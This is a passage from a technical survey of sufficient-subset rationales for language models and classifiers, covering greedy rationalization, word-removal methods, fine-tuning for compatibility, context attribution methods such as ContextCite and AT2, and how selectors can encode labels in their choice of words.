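and give it an input in which every variable is true. The network outputs "true" because of the part in brackets. Now let "false" be the filler, so that dropping an input makes that variable false. Once any input is missing, the part in brackets fails, and the output stays "true" only if the remaining inputs satisfy φ. A sufficient subset smaller than the whole input therefore exists exactly when φ is satisfiable.

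For example, let φ be "(a or b) and not (a and b)". This formula is false when both variables are true. Keeping only a makes a true and b false, which satisfies φ, so a alone is a sufficient subset. If φ were a contradiction, only the full input would be sufficient.

Finding a subset that is nearly the smallest is also hard in the worst case. Bassan, Eliav and Gur state that for n inputs, it is NP-hard to guarantee a subset within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the smallest, for any ε above zero. Adding many dummy inputs to the part of the construction in brackets, but not to φ, shows why. With 100 real variables and 9,900 dummies, the smallest sufficient subset has at most 100 inputs if φ is satisfiable and all 10,000 if it isn't. A method that always came within a factor of 50 would return at most 5,000 inputs in the first case, so we could use the size of its subset to tell whether φ is satisfiable.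 As more dummies are added, the factor approaches n, which returning the whole text already achieves whenever the smallest rationale has at least one word.

These proofs rely on networks built to be difficult. They rule out a fast method that works for every network, but they don't show how well a simple search works on a language model trained on ordinary text.

### Greedy rationalization

Vafa and colleagues' search adds one token at a time:

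1. Start with only the last token before the prediction, yₜ₋₁.
2. If yₜ is the model's top prediction from the selected tokens, stop.
3. Otherwise, try each remaining token in turn. Add it to the selected tokens and compute the probability of yₜ.
4. Keep the token that gives the highest probability, and go back to step 2.

In symbols, each round replaces S with S ∪ {j}, where j is the position outside S that maximizes p(yₜ | y_S∪{j}). The search works with any model that gives sensible predictions from incomplete texts. GPT-2 does this only after some extra training.

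GPT-2 predicts from the last token's representation, so every rationale includes that token whether or not it matters. The tokens the search adds next are more informative, and so is their order. The second token added is the one that most helps the prediction when combined with the last token alone.

At each step, the search adds the context token that makes yₜ most probable. It stops as soon as yₜ is more probable than every other possible next token, so it may stop while the probability of yₜ is still low.

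For translation, the model has two sources of words: the source sentence x and the part of the translation it has already produced. A rationale then has two parts, and the objective counts both:

minimize |Sₓ| + |S_y| subject to argmax p(y′ | x_Sₓ, y_S_y) = yₜ

In each round, the search adds the word from the source sentence or the translation that most raises the probability of the generated token. If a model translates "Das ist ein Hund" as "This is a dog", a sensible rationale for "dog" would contain "Hund" and perhaps the English word "a".

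### What the search costs

Suppose the context has t tokens and the final rationale has m. In the round that brings the selection to k tokens, there are t − k + 1 candidates, and the model has to process k tokens for each. A transformer's attention layers compare every token with every other, which takes about k² comparisons. The total is at most

t × (1² + 2² + … + m²) = t × m(m + 1)(2m + 1)/6

which for large m is about m³t/3, so the cost is of order m³t. It grows only in proportion to the length of the context, as long as the rationale stays short. If the rationale grows to include nearly the whole context, the cost is of order t⁴.

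Carter and colleagues' search deletes words from the full text instead, so nearly all its evaluations use a long input. The table compares the two searches for a context of 1,000 tokens and a rationale of ten. The greedy search starts with the last token included. The deletion search is assumed to replace each deleted word with a filler, which keeps the input at full length.

| | Model evaluations | Tokens processed | Comparisons in attention |
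|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary prediction | 1 | 1,000 | 1 million |
| Greedy search | 9,000 | 54,000 | 0.38 million |
| Deletion search | 500,000 | 500 million | 500 billion |

The count in the last column understates the computation needed to find a ten-token rationale, putting it below that of the prediction itself. At GPT-2's context lengths, most of a transformer's computation is done on each token separately, and the search processes 54 times as many tokens as the prediction does. This part of the search's computation grows with m²t. The equivalent of 54 predictions is still manageable, and all the evaluations within a round can run at the same time. Trying every set of ten tokens that includes the last one would take about 2.6 × 10²¹ evaluations.

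However, the search starts again for every generated token. With a context of 100,000 tokens, which is ordinary for current models, finding a ten-token rationale for one generated token takes around 900,000 evaluations.

### A run that returns one word too many

The classifier from the "not bad beer" example shows how the search can go wrong. Suppose the target is a probability of at least 0.75 for "positive", and the search starts with no words, since a classifier does not need the last word.

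| Round | Probability with each candidate added | Word chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | not 0.45, bad 0.10, beer 0.60 | beer |
| 2 | not 0.45, bad 0.12 | not |
| 3 | bad 0.85 | bad |

The search returns all three words, although "not bad" is enough at 0.80. It picks "beer" first because "not" and "bad" each lower the probability when added alone. In the second round, both remaining words lower the probability, and the search adds the one that lowers it less. The result would be the same if the search started with the last word, as it does for a language model, because that word is "beer".

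The result isn't minimal even in the weak sense, since one can remove "beer" and stay above 0.75. Trying to delete each selected word once at the end would take only m more evaluations, and here it would remove "beer". Carter and colleagues' search finds "not bad" in this example because it starts from the full review, where "not" and "bad" are already together.

The mistake could be much larger in a longer review. If ten filler words each raised the probability by 0.02, while "not" and "bad" still lowered it unless both were present, the search would add all ten fillers, raising the probability from 0.55 to 0.75, and never reach "not bad". If there were a hundred fillers that each added 0.002, it would add all hundred. The smallest rationale has two words in both cases, so there is no limit to how many times longer the greedy one can be.

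### Why set cover gives no guarantee

Greedy searches often come with a guarantee. The best-known case is the set cover problem, which looks similar to this one. The task is to choose as few sets as possible from a collection so that together they contain every element. Suppose the elements are 1 to 5 and the sets are {1, 2, 3}, {2, 4}, {3, 4} and {4, 5}. The greedy method always takes the set with the most uncovered elements, so it picks {1, 2, 3} and then {4, 5}, which is the best possible answer.

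It doesn't always do that well, but for n elements it never uses more than 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n times the smallest number of sets. That limit is about 2.3 times for five elements and 7.5 times for a thousand. A similar limit should apply to rationales if words act like sets that each cover part of the evidence for a prediction.

The guarantee depends on two properties of coverage. Coverage is monotone, meaning that adding a set never uncovers anything, and submodular, meaning that a set adds less when more is already covered. Together, these properties ensure that if a few sets can cover everything that remains, at least one of them covers a good share of it by itself. The greedy method will choose that set or a better one.

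Words have neither property. Adding "bad" to an empty subset lowers the probability of "positive" by 0.45, while adding it to "not" raises the probability by 0.35. The pair is useful although neither word helps alone, so scoring words one at a time gives no reason to start with either. A search that does this is most likely to undervalue or leave out words like "not", which change the effect of other words.

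Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, analyze the same kind of greedy search with a threshold. They score a subset by the probability that the prediction stays the same when the inputs outside it vary at random. They show that, for a single input, both properties can fail even in tiny formulas, so the failures aren't specific to language.

One of Vafa and colleagues' examples is "x₁ or x₂", where x₁ is false and x₂ is true, so the output is "true". With nothing fixed, a random input gives "true" three times out of four. Fixing x₁ at "false" lowers that to one in two, so the score isn't monotone. Their other example is "(x₁ or x₂) and x₃" with all three variables true. Fixing x₁ raises the score by 1/8 when nothing else is fixed, by 0 when x₂ is already fixed, and by 1/4 when x₃ is already fixed. The gain from fixing x₁ can therefore shrink or grow when other inputs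 are fixed first.

Guarantees do exist if one averages the score over all examples and picks a single subset of features for the whole dataset. Bassan, Huang and Katz prove that adding a feature to the subset never lowers this averaged score. They also prove that, under further assumptions, including that the features are independent of each other, greedy search finds a subset whose size is within a known factor of the smallest. This could help with a medical model that always receives the same twenty measurements. It is of little use for text, because the fifth word may be "Tuesday" in one sentence and "bad" in the next, and words depend heavily on each other.

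So the case for greedy rationalization has to come from experiments.

### Analogies with a distractor

In 2021, Vafa and colleagues ran their language-model tests on GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters. In the first test, they put pairs of related words into templates. Each text includes the first word, continues with an unrelated distractor sentence, and stops where the second word should come. For the pair "Japan" and "Tokyo", the text might describe a traveler who lands in Japan, remembers a strange dream and then looks for a hotel in the capital. The rationale for "Tokyo" should contain "Japan" and nothing about the dream.

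The alternatives in this comparison give each token an importance score. Some use attention, the weight the model's attention layers put on the token. Others use gradients, which measure how much a small change to the token's numerical representation would change the prediction. To build a rationale, one adds tokens from the highest score down until the model makes the right prediction.

Greedy rationales had a mean length of 7.1 tokens, compared with 14.5 for the best alternative. Vafa and colleagues also ran an exhaustive search to see how close the greedy rationales were to the true minimum. In the 40 cases where it found an optimum of at most six tokens, the greedy rationales were 1.2 times as long on average. Searching for longer optima would take much more computation, since a 40-token context has about 576,000 sets of six tokens that include the last one, and 212 million such sets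 of ten. But the greedy search probably also does better when the optimum is short, so the ratio may be worse in cases with longer optima.

The released code repeats the test with GPT-2 Medium, a smaller model that fits on a single graphics card. These are the results that Vafa and colleagues give for it:

| Method | Mean length | Length relative to optimum | No distractor words |
|---|---|---|---|
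| Greedy | 7.8 | 1.1 | 63% |
| Attention, all layers | 11.2 | 2.3 | 32% |
| Attention, last layer | 14.9 | 2.7 | 31% |
| Gradient norms | 14.9 | 2.7 | 22% |
| Integrated gradients | 31.9 | 6.0 | 4% |
| Gradient × embedding | 33.1 | 6.0 | 10% |
| Attention rollout | 37.6 | 7.0 | 4% |

Nearly every rationale from every method contained the first word of the pair, so the methods differ in how much else they include. The greedy search's shorter rationales are unsurprising, since it is the only method here that tries to keep them short. The others score all the tokens once, using the full context. If a text mentions Japan twice, both mentions may get a high score, although the second adds little once the first is in the rationale. The greedy search recalculates after every choice, so it would skip the second mention.

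The share of rationales without distractor words is a more independent test, and the result is mixed. With GPT-2 Large, only 43% of the greedy rationales were free of words from sentences irrelevant to the answer. The search may have added unnecessary words, as with "beer", or some of those words may be necessary for the model to rank the right token first when most of the text is missing. The near-optimal lengths in the 40 checked cases are some evidence against the search adding many unnecessary words, but they are not conclusive. The 20-point difference between two versions of GPT-2 shows that this figure depends heavily on the model, not just on the search.

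### Passages annotated by people

The second test compares rationales with the words people choose. Lambada is a set of story passages whose last word people can guess from the whole passage but not from the last sentence alone. Vafa and colleagues collected human annotations of the words that help predict the last word in 107 of these passages.

With GPT-2 Large, the greedy rationales had an F1 of 0.35 against the annotations, compared with 0.28 for the best alternative. The figures for GPT-2 Medium are similar, and they come with lengths:

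| Method | Mean length | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 18.9 | 0.34 |
| Attention, all layers | 51.3 | 0.26 |
| Gradient norms | 53.4 | 0.25 |
| Attention, last layer | 53.0 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients | 67.0 | 0.21 |
| Gradient × embedding | 66.6 | 0.21 |
| Attention rollout | 72.6 | 0.18 |

Length explains much of this. A rationale of more than 50 tokens has to include many that no annotator marked, which lowers its precision and therefore its F1. Comparing the methods after the same number of tokens removes this effect and changes the ranking. After five tokens, attention across all layers was ahead of the greedy search.

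Attention scores thus seem to be at least as good as the greedy method at ranking the words people consider relevant near the top. But they are much worse at finding a small set of words that is enough for the model's prediction, which is what a rationale needs. Although the F1 of 0.35 suggests that greedy rationales look more human, that advantage depends on letting each method stop at its own length.

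An F1 of 0.35 is also low. It could mean that GPT-2 uses different clues than people do to predict the last word, or that the search picks one sufficient set where annotators marked another. We can't tell which from the score alone.

### Two tests on translation

The translation tests use a transformer trained to translate German into English. In the first test, Vafa and colleagues joined random pairs of examples, using the model's own translations, so that the model received two unrelated German sentences and their English translations. A rationale for a word in one example should contain nothing from the other. This is a cleaner test than agreement with annotators, because the way the examples are built determines which words are irrelevant.

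The table shows the average number of words from the wrong example in each rationale, and the share of rationales that contained any. The figures come from the released code.

| Method | Wrong German words, mean | Wrong English words, mean | Any wrong German words | Any wrong English words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.12 | 0.12 | 9% | 2% |
| Gradient norms | 0.40 | 0.44 | 6% | 6% |
| Attention, all layers | 0.58 | 0.80 | 8% | 12% |
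| Attention, last layer | 0.63 | 2.41 | 9% | 24% |
| Integrated gradients | 2.08 | 1.68 | 23% | 14% |
| Gradient × embedding | 6.25 | 5.57 | 42% | 41% |

The greedy search made the fewest errors overall, but 9% of its rationales included words from the wrong German sentence, compared with 6% for gradient norms and 8% for attention across all layers. When gradient-norm rationales did include wrong words, they had about seven on average, compared with one or two for the greedy search. This is probably because gradient norms rank the words in a fixed order, so if a word the model needs is ranked low, every word above it has to be added first. The greedy search can add that word as soon as it helps.

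For the second test, Vafa and colleagues took sentence pairs in which people had marked which German words correspond to which English ones, and compared the rationales with these alignments. In the table, an alignment error rate of 0 is a perfect match. The last column is the share of cases in which a method's first choice was an aligned word.

| Method | Mean length | Alignment error | F1 | First choice aligned |
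|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 4.9 | 0.78 | 0.24 | 64% |
| Gradient norms | 10.2 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 63% |
| Attention, all layers | 10.7 | 0.82 | 0.15 | 66% |
| Attention, last layer | 10.8 | 0.84 | 0.15 | 59% |
| Integrated gradients | 11.3 | 0.85 | 0.14 | 42% |
| Gradient × embedding | 13.2 | 0.90 | 0.12 | 40% |

The error rates are high for every method, partly because alignments and rationales differ. The alignment for "dog" is "Hund", but the model may also need other words to predict that a noun comes next, and the search should include them.

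Length again accounts for much of the greedy search's lead in F1. If the alignment consists of one word, a ten-word rationale that contains it has an F1 of 0.18, and a five-word rationale that contains it has an F1 of 0.33. Halving the length would therefore nearly double the score even if the words were ranked no better. The last column removes this effect because it is based on one word per method. Attention across all layers is slightly ahead of the greedy search and gradient norms in that column.

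## What a model predicts when most of the text is removed

Every test of sufficiency runs a model on a text with words missing. Select-then-predict models are trained on such texts, but GPT-2 and most classifiers aren't. If a model without this training changes its answer when we remove a word, the word may have mattered, or the model may be reacting to the gap. The result also depends on how we remove the word.

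### Ways of removing a word

Suppose a classifier labels "a good beer" positive, and we want to know whether "good beer" is sufficient.

The simplest way to remove "a" from "a good beer" is to delete it. The classifier then receives "good beer", a natural phrase, so the test seems fair. But deletion rarely leaves such natural text. Cutting a long review down to eight scattered words produces a text unlike anything the classifier trained on.

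Masking replaces each removed word with a fixed filler, so the other words keep their positions. BERT has a mask token for this, but its pretraining hides only about 15% of the tokens, while a test of a short rationale may hide 90%. Other fillers are the padding token that brings short texts up to a standard length, a row of zeros, and the average of all the words' numerical representations. Carter and colleagues use the average and found that zeros changed predictions more, which suggests that zeros aren't neutral.

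We can also fill the gap with random words and count how often the prediction stays the same. Suppose the word before "good beer" is "a" 70% of the time, "very" 20% and "not" 10%. If only "not" changes the prediction, it stays the same 90% of the time. If we instead draw the word uniformly from a vocabulary of 30,000, "not" comes up on average once in 30,000 draws, but most of the texts are gibberish like "carburetor good beer".

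The strictest test requires the prediction to stay the same under every possible replacement of the other words. "Good beer" fails this test because one possible replacement is "not", which changes the prediction. The same two words are sufficient when the other words are deleted, and they are sufficient at a 90% standard but not at 95%.

Bassan, Eliav and Gur define three of these versions formally. If x_S stands for the selected words, z for whatever fills the other positions and f for the predicted class, a rationale is

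- baseline sufficient if f(x_S, z) = f(x) for one fixed z
- probabilistically sufficient if f(x_S, z) = f(x) with probability at least 1 − δ when z is random
- robustly sufficient if f(x_S, z) = f(x) for every z in an allowed set

### What it takes to prove sufficiency

Robust sufficiency is attractive when mistakes have serious consequences, because it guarantees that no allowed change to the unselected words could alter the prediction. The guarantee is easy to check for a linear classifier. Suppose "good" adds 2 to the score, "fresh" adds 1 and "flat" subtracts 1.5, and a score above 0 means positive. A review contains "good" and "fresh" but not "flat". If we keep "good" and allow each of the other two words to be present or absent, the worst case is a review with "flat" and without "fresh". Its score is 0.5, which is still positive, so "good" is provably sufficient.

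Neural networks have no such shortcut, because the effect of replacing one word depends on the other replacements. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, there are about 6 × 10^44 ways to fill ten gaps. Bassan, Eliav and Gur prove that finding the smallest robust rationale belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists believe are harder than the NP-complete baseline version. Even checking whether one candidate is robust is difficult, so researchers have proved robustness mostly for decision trees, linear models and small neural networks.

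This standard would also be too strict for ordinary text. A "not" could fit in almost any gap in a review, so a robust rationale would have to include nearly every word. The usual compromise is to allow only small changes to the original input. This suits images, where each unselected pixel might be allowed to change by at most 0.12.

Bassan, Eliav and Gur's method, sufficient subset training (SST), gives a network a second output that scores each part of the input. The parts that score at least 0.5 form the rationale. During training, the network makes a second prediction with the other parts replaced, and a loss penalizes any difference from the first. Another loss keeps the rationale short. For robust sufficiency, an attack algorithm searches for the replacement that changes the prediction most. A failed attack is good evidence of sufficiency but not proof, since a different attack might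 succeed.

The table shows results for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The last three columns give the share of test images for which the rationale was sufficient under each kind of replacement.

| Rationale | Pixels kept | Small changes | Random values | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carter et al.'s search | 2.35% | 98.1% | 90.7% | 46.1% |
| SST, trained with small changes | 1.42% | 99.3% | | |
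| SST, trained with random values | 0.65% | | 99.1% | |
| SST, trained with zeros | 23.69% | | | 96.5% |

The supposedly strictest version needs far fewer pixels than the version with zeros because it covers every small change but not large ones, such as setting a bright pixel to zero. If small changes never affected a classifier's predictions, its robust rationales could be empty. The strength of the guarantee therefore depends on which replacements it covers. In the first row, the same rationales pass one test nearly every time and fail another more than half the time, so a claim of sufficiency means little if the replacement isn't specified.

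On film reviews, SST kept 29.0% of the words when mask tokens filled the gaps, and these rationales were sufficient for 98.1% of the test reviews. When random words filled the gaps, it kept 49.7% of the words, and the rationales were sufficient for 95.7% of the reviews. Random words can push the prediction toward the other label, so the rationale has to keep more of the original wording. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in both cases. The text experiments did not include a robust version.

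### Making predictions from partial texts agree with predictions from whole ones

A language model already contains an answer to what should fill a gap, because it assigns probabilities to the missing words. Vafa and colleagues use this to define what the model ought to predict from an incomplete text. With three tokens, the second of them missing, it is

p(y₃ | y₁) = Σ f(y₃ | y₁, y₂ = k) · f(y₂ = k | y₁)

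where f is the model's prediction from a complete context and the sum runs over every token k that could fill the gap. Suppose the first token is "The", and the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.6 as the second token, "cat" 0.3 and "tree" 0.1. If "barked" follows "The dog" with probability 0.30, "The cat" with 0.01 and "The tree" with 0, its probability given only "The" is 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.183. (If the gap came before a token we keep, the weights would also have to reflect how well each candidate fits that token.)

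A model is compatible if its direct predictions from incomplete texts match these sums. Computing the sums each time isn't practical, because for GPT-2 a sum has about 50,000 terms when one token is missing and 2.5 billion when two are.

Vafa and colleagues instead train the model with word dropout, which hides random tokens and has the model predict the next token from the rest. The loss is lowest when the probability the model gives each token equals how often that token follows the fragment. With enough data and capacity, the model's predictions from fragments and from whole texts both match the true frequencies, so they are consistent with each other. EVAL-X, a method for scoring rationales, relies on the same kind of training.

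They first tested this on an artificial language. Each string has 17 random zeros and ones, then an equals sign, then whichever digit was more common. The correct prediction from part of a string follows from counting the ways to complete it. If the model receives only some of the digits and all of them are ones, these are the probabilities that the last digit is also a one:

| Ones shown | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
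|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "1" | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

When given only a few digits, a transformer trained only on complete strings was far too confident, while one trained with word dropout came close to the correct probabilities. The two performed equally well on complete strings, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the difference.

The table also shows that, even for a perfectly compatible model, the size of a rationale depends on how sufficiency is defined. A single 1 is enough to make "1" the top answer, five are enough for 90% confidence, and nine guarantee the answer. None of these rationales shows that the model's answer depends on a count of all 17 digits.

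### Fine-tuning GPT-2

When the only token GPT-2 received was "the", placed anywhere but the first position, its top prediction for the next token was another "the". Vafa and colleagues fixed this by fine-tuning the model with word dropout, but they had to change how the dropout selected subsets of the input.

Vafa and colleagues trained the model on the full context half the time. For the other half, they drew a size from 1 to the full length, with each size equally likely, and then a random subset of that size. At GPT-2's full length of 1,024 tokens, roughly one training sequence in 230 then has fewer than ten tokens. If every subset were equally likely instead, which amounts to keeping each token with probability 0.5, subsets would have 464 to 560 tokens 99% of the time. The probability of fewer than ten would be below 10^−284, so the model would practically never train on long texts reduced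 to the size of a typical rationale.

For translation, the other half of the training dropped so many tokens that each sentence kept only one on average, because rationales for translated words are very short.

Fine-tuning GPT-2 Large took 15 hours on one graphics card. It did not worsen the model's ordinary predictions, and perplexity on unseen text fell from 18.3 to 17.1. A perplexity of 18 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 18 equally likely tokens. Vafa and colleagues think the model improved because the test text resembled the fine-tuning data more than GPT-2's original training data. The translation model scored 34.8 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, both before and after fine-tuning.

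These averages don't show that the fine-tuned model uses the same words as the original for each prediction, and the rationales suggest that something changed. In the test with related word pairs, the original model's greedy rationales averaged 13.1 tokens, and 30% were free of distractor words. The fine-tuned model's averaged 7.1 tokens, and 43% were free of distractors. Some of the extra tokens in the original model's rationales may be there only because GPT-2 doesn't behave normally without them, not because they carry information about the answer. But the shorter rationales explain the fine-tuned model's predictions rather than the original's.

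Compatibility also makes rationales more informative about the language and less informative about the model. If a model predicts perfectly from every fragment, its smallest rationale consists of words that would be enough for any ideal reader of English. Two compatible models would therefore have the same rationales even if they processed the whole text in completely different ways.

### Nonsense that is sufficient

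Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, show what can happen without such training. Their method, input reduction, repeatedly deletes the least important word as long as the prediction stays the same. One of the models they test answers questions about a paragraph, and they shorten only the question. In one example, the paragraph says that Nikola Tesla spent John Jacob Astor's money on his experiments in Colorado Springs. Asked "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", the model answers with these experiments. It gives the same answer when the question is reduced to "did", and its confidence rises from 0.78 to 0.91.

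Questions about paragraphs and questions about pictures both shrank to an average of 2.3 words. In a third task, deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first, the second sentence shrank to an average of 1.5 words. People's F1 score on the questions about paragraphs fell from 80.6 to 31.7 when they answered the reduced versions. They picked a reduced question over one cut to the same length by random deletion only 54% of the time.

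"Did" meets the usual definition of a sufficient rationale, but what it explains depends on why the model's prediction stays the same. The model may barely use the question because the paragraph has one obvious answer, in which case "did" is an accurate explanation of a poor model. Or, as Feng and colleagues see it, the model may use the question normally but be overconfident when it receives an incomplete one.

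In another of their examples, a paragraph says where two football teams practiced, and the question asks about the Broncos. Input reduction deletes "Broncos" first, but the model still gives the Broncos' practice site with a confidence of about 0.9. Without that word, a compatible model should be unsure which team the question means. The example doesn't show whether the model used "Broncos" in the full question, because a model that ignored the word from the start would produce the same result.

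Feng and colleagues repaired their models by fine-tuning them to be as uncertain as possible on the reduced inputs while still answering the complete ones correctly. Accuracy hardly changed, and the average reduced question about a paragraph grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words. The question about Tesla now shrank only to "spend Astor money on?". People's F1 score on reduced questions rose to 51.6. Fine-tuning on randomly shortened inputs did not have these effects.

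That is compatible with the success of random dropout for GPT-2 because the training targets differ. Feng and colleagues train the model to treat the leftover words as uninformative about the answer, whereas Vafa and colleagues train it to estimate how much evidence those words provide. The second target is safer because even a single word like "excellent" is evidence about a review.

Carter and colleagues' rationales look much more sensible, although they didn't retrain their models either. For beer reviews with a positive prediction for smell, the rationales include groups of words such as "smell", "amazing" and "wonderful". This is probably partly because Carter and colleagues required a score of at least 0.85 from the selected words, while Feng and colleagues required only that the answer stay the same. A review filled entirely with average words doesn't reach 0.85, so the selected words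 have to supply evidence for the prediction.

Carter and colleagues collect several rationales from one text by masking each one they find and searching the remaining words, until the model's prediction from those words falls below the threshold. The collection is therefore comprehensive in a limited sense, because the model would not make the same decision with all the rationales masked.

They used these collections to compare a convolutional network, which mostly responds to short phrases, with a recurrent network that predicts smell ratings about equally well. Rationales from one network were usually insufficient for the other. When they grouped similar rationales, "delicious" and "very nice" came only from the convolutional network, while 70% of the rationales in the group with "complex aroma" came from the recurrent network. The convolutional network thus seems worse at telling praise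 for the smell from praise in general, a difference that can't be seen from the networks' similar accuracy scores.

In Feng and colleagues' case, a second model did make the same prediction for 81.3% of the reduced sentences. So nonsensical leftovers aren't always specific to one network, and may reflect patterns in the training data that both networks learned.

### Optimizing the mask instead of the model

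In *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, Brinner and Zarrieß (2025) try to avoid nonsensical rationales by restricting the search, without changing the classifier. As in their single-transformer model, the mask can replace a word partly or fully with a neutral filler, here the padding token, and the class should be likely with the selected words and unlikely without them. Unlike that model, this method uses gradient descent to adjust the mask itself, one text at a time.

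Gradient descent easily finds unusual inputs that produce high scores, and a partly masked word is already an unusual input. The method therefore adds noise and favors masks that give neighboring words similar values. This makes it harder to select scattered words that happen to produce a high score, and it keeps neighboring words such as "not" and "good" together.

On film reviews, the rationales had an F1 of 0.473 against human annotations, compared with 0.436 for the best other method tested. The score fell to 0.447 without the preference for similar neighbors. Averaged over different rationale lengths, the correct label's probability was only 0.028 lower with the selected words alone than with the whole text. Removing the selected words lowered it by 0.518. Both tests replace missing words with padding tokens, as the method does when selecting words, so they measure sufficiency under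 the same filler that the selection was optimized for. Finding one rationale takes hundreds of passes through the classifier, or two to three minutes with BERT.

### How much recent text is enough

Current language models work with thousands of tokens, and their users usually care about whole answers. Keeping only the most recent text is one way to make the search for a sufficient subset manageable. This kind of removal is also less disruptive, because the remaining text reads like a document that starts partway through.

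*Short-Context Dominance* measures how much of the preceding text three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters need to predict the next token. It first hides all but the last 32 tokens from the model's attention, then reveals earlier ones until the model confidently predicts the correct token. In documents of 1,000 to 7,000 tokens, 75–80% of predictions needed at most the last 96 tokens. With steps of 64 tokens, a 7,000-token context takes at most about 110 evaluations, and most predictions need only one or two.

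The figure covers only tokens that the models predict correctly and confidently from the full context. It probably overstates how often recent text is enough, because many of these tokens are easy to predict, such as the end of a word or a common phrase.

This result also depends on preserving only the model's top answer. When the researchers required the whole probability distribution to stay close to the original, more predictions needed a long context. Under their strictest setting, the context lengths needed were more evenly spread, and among shorter texts many predictions needed either very little of the context or nearly all of it.

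### Tracing an answer to its sources

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) removes whole sentences and measures the effect on a model's whole answer. After a model answers a question about an article, the method deletes about half of the article's sentences at random, calculates how likely the model would now be to give the same answer, and repeats this with other random deletions. It then fits a linear formula that predicts the log-odds of the answer from which sentences are present. Each sentence's weight is its score. A penalty sets most weights to zero, since an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 rounds of deletion were enough for an article of 98 sentences.

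With 32 deletions per answer, the scores were at least as good as those from attention, gradients and text similarity at finding sentences whose removal made the answer less likely. The scores also predicted the effects of new random deletions well. When the researchers planted a malicious instruction in the text, the instruction got the highest score more than 95% of the time.

These scores answer a different question from a rationale. Suppose the log-odds of an answer are +3 when the model has the information it needs and −3 when it doesn't. In one article, two sentences state the same fact, so either is enough. In another, the answer combines two facts from two sentences, so the model needs both. Leaving out the sparsity penalty, these are the results:

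| | Either sentence is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Drop when one sentence is deleted | 0 | 6 |
| Weight of each sentence in the linear formula | 3 | 3 |
| Smallest sufficient set | one sentence | two sentences |

The linear formula gives the same weights in both cases because it averages over texts in which the other sentence is present half the time. Deleting one sentence at a time makes repeated facts look irrelevant. Only the smallest sufficient set shows how much of the text the model needs, but used alone, it would leave out one of the two sentences that state the same fact.

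ContextCite's scores can still help build something like a rationale. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring sentences and had Llama-3-8B answer again. Its answers improved on two sets of questions. But as with Lei and colleagues' forum questions, if the model answers better from the shortened text, that text can't fully explain the original answers.

### Cheaper ways to estimate the effect of removal

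ContextCite needs 32 to 256 extra passes through the model for each answer or statement. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) reduces this number with AT2, a method that learns from deletions once. A transformer has many attention heads, each with its own weights on the earlier tokens, and some heads' weights indicate a sentence's influence much better than others'. AT2 gives each head a coefficient, so a model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 coefficients. It fits them to the measured effects of random deletions in training examples. For a new answer, AT2 adds up the attention weights, each multiplied by its head's coefficient, and needs no further deletions.

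AT2 performed about as well as methods that delete sentences anew for every answer. A plain average of attention over heads was much less dependable. In the ContextCite experiments, it came close to the best method with Llama-3-8B but did poorly with Phi-3-mini. AT2 can also score sentences in the reasoning that some models write before they answer.

*Tokengeist* (2026) compares ContextCite with attention-based scoring on long conversations in which a model uses tools. ContextCite took 64 passes over the conversation for each attribution, while attention-based scoring took one. Attention-based scoring also located the relevant text within a turn more accurately, with an F1 of 46–48 compared with about 40 on one set of conversations. These results make ContextCite's extra passes harder to justify for locating a source, but they don't show that attention better measures the effect of deleting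 text, which is a different task.

Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) return to single tokens in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*. Measuring the effect of removing each token normally takes one evaluation per token. Their algorithm treats removal as a gradual reduction in the attention to a token. Backpropagation gives the effect of a slight reduction for all tokens at once, and random combinations of reductions help estimate how the effect changes as a token is removed completely.

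The number of evaluations grows in proportion to √log(1/ε)/ε, where ε is the permitted error, so halving the error slightly more than doubles the number of evaluations. A longer prompt doesn't require more evaluations, but each one takes longer. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no algorithm with the same kind of access to the model can do better by more than a constant factor.

The guarantee requires stability, meaning that the more complicated effects of fading, including interactions among many tokens, are small. Stability depends partly on how one implements the fading. Measurements on Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, were consistent with stability. Even exact scores would describe the removal of one token at a time, so a fact that appears twice in the prompt could still score near zero in both places.

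## When the choice of words gives away the answer

The selector reads the whole text before choosing a rationale, so its choice of words can carry information about the words it leaves out. In the extreme case, the selector predicts the label itself and encodes it in the rationale. For example, it could select only the word "the" from every positive beer review and only a comma from every negative one. The predictor could learn this code and get nearly every label right, although neither "the" nor a comma describes the beer.

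Researchers call it encoding when the choice of words gives away the answer. In Liu and colleagues' example of a rationale that was just a period, the predictor output "positive" when the period was selected and "negative" when it was not. Encoding can be the best solution under the usual training objective, so better training makes it more likely. Interlocking, by contrast, is a failure to reach the best solution.

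### One selected input can carry the label

In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) prove this for select-then-predict models that work on any kind of input, including images and medical records. They focus on L2X, which selects a fixed number of inputs, and INVASE, which is penalized for each input it selects. Both models train the selector and predictor together and replace the unselected inputs with a fixed filler, which lets the predictor tell which positions the selector chose.

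Their first lemma assumes that the inputs determine the label with certainty and that there are at least as many inputs as possible labels. An optimally trained selector with a penalty for each selected input then picks at most one input per example. The proof assigns each label its own mask. For example, a 28 × 28 image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, so the first pixel could stand for "0", the second for "1", and so on through "9". The selector classifies the image and selects the matching pixel, and the predictor maps that pixel back to its digit. The predictions are perfect whatever the pixel's color, and selecting more pixels would only raise the penalty.

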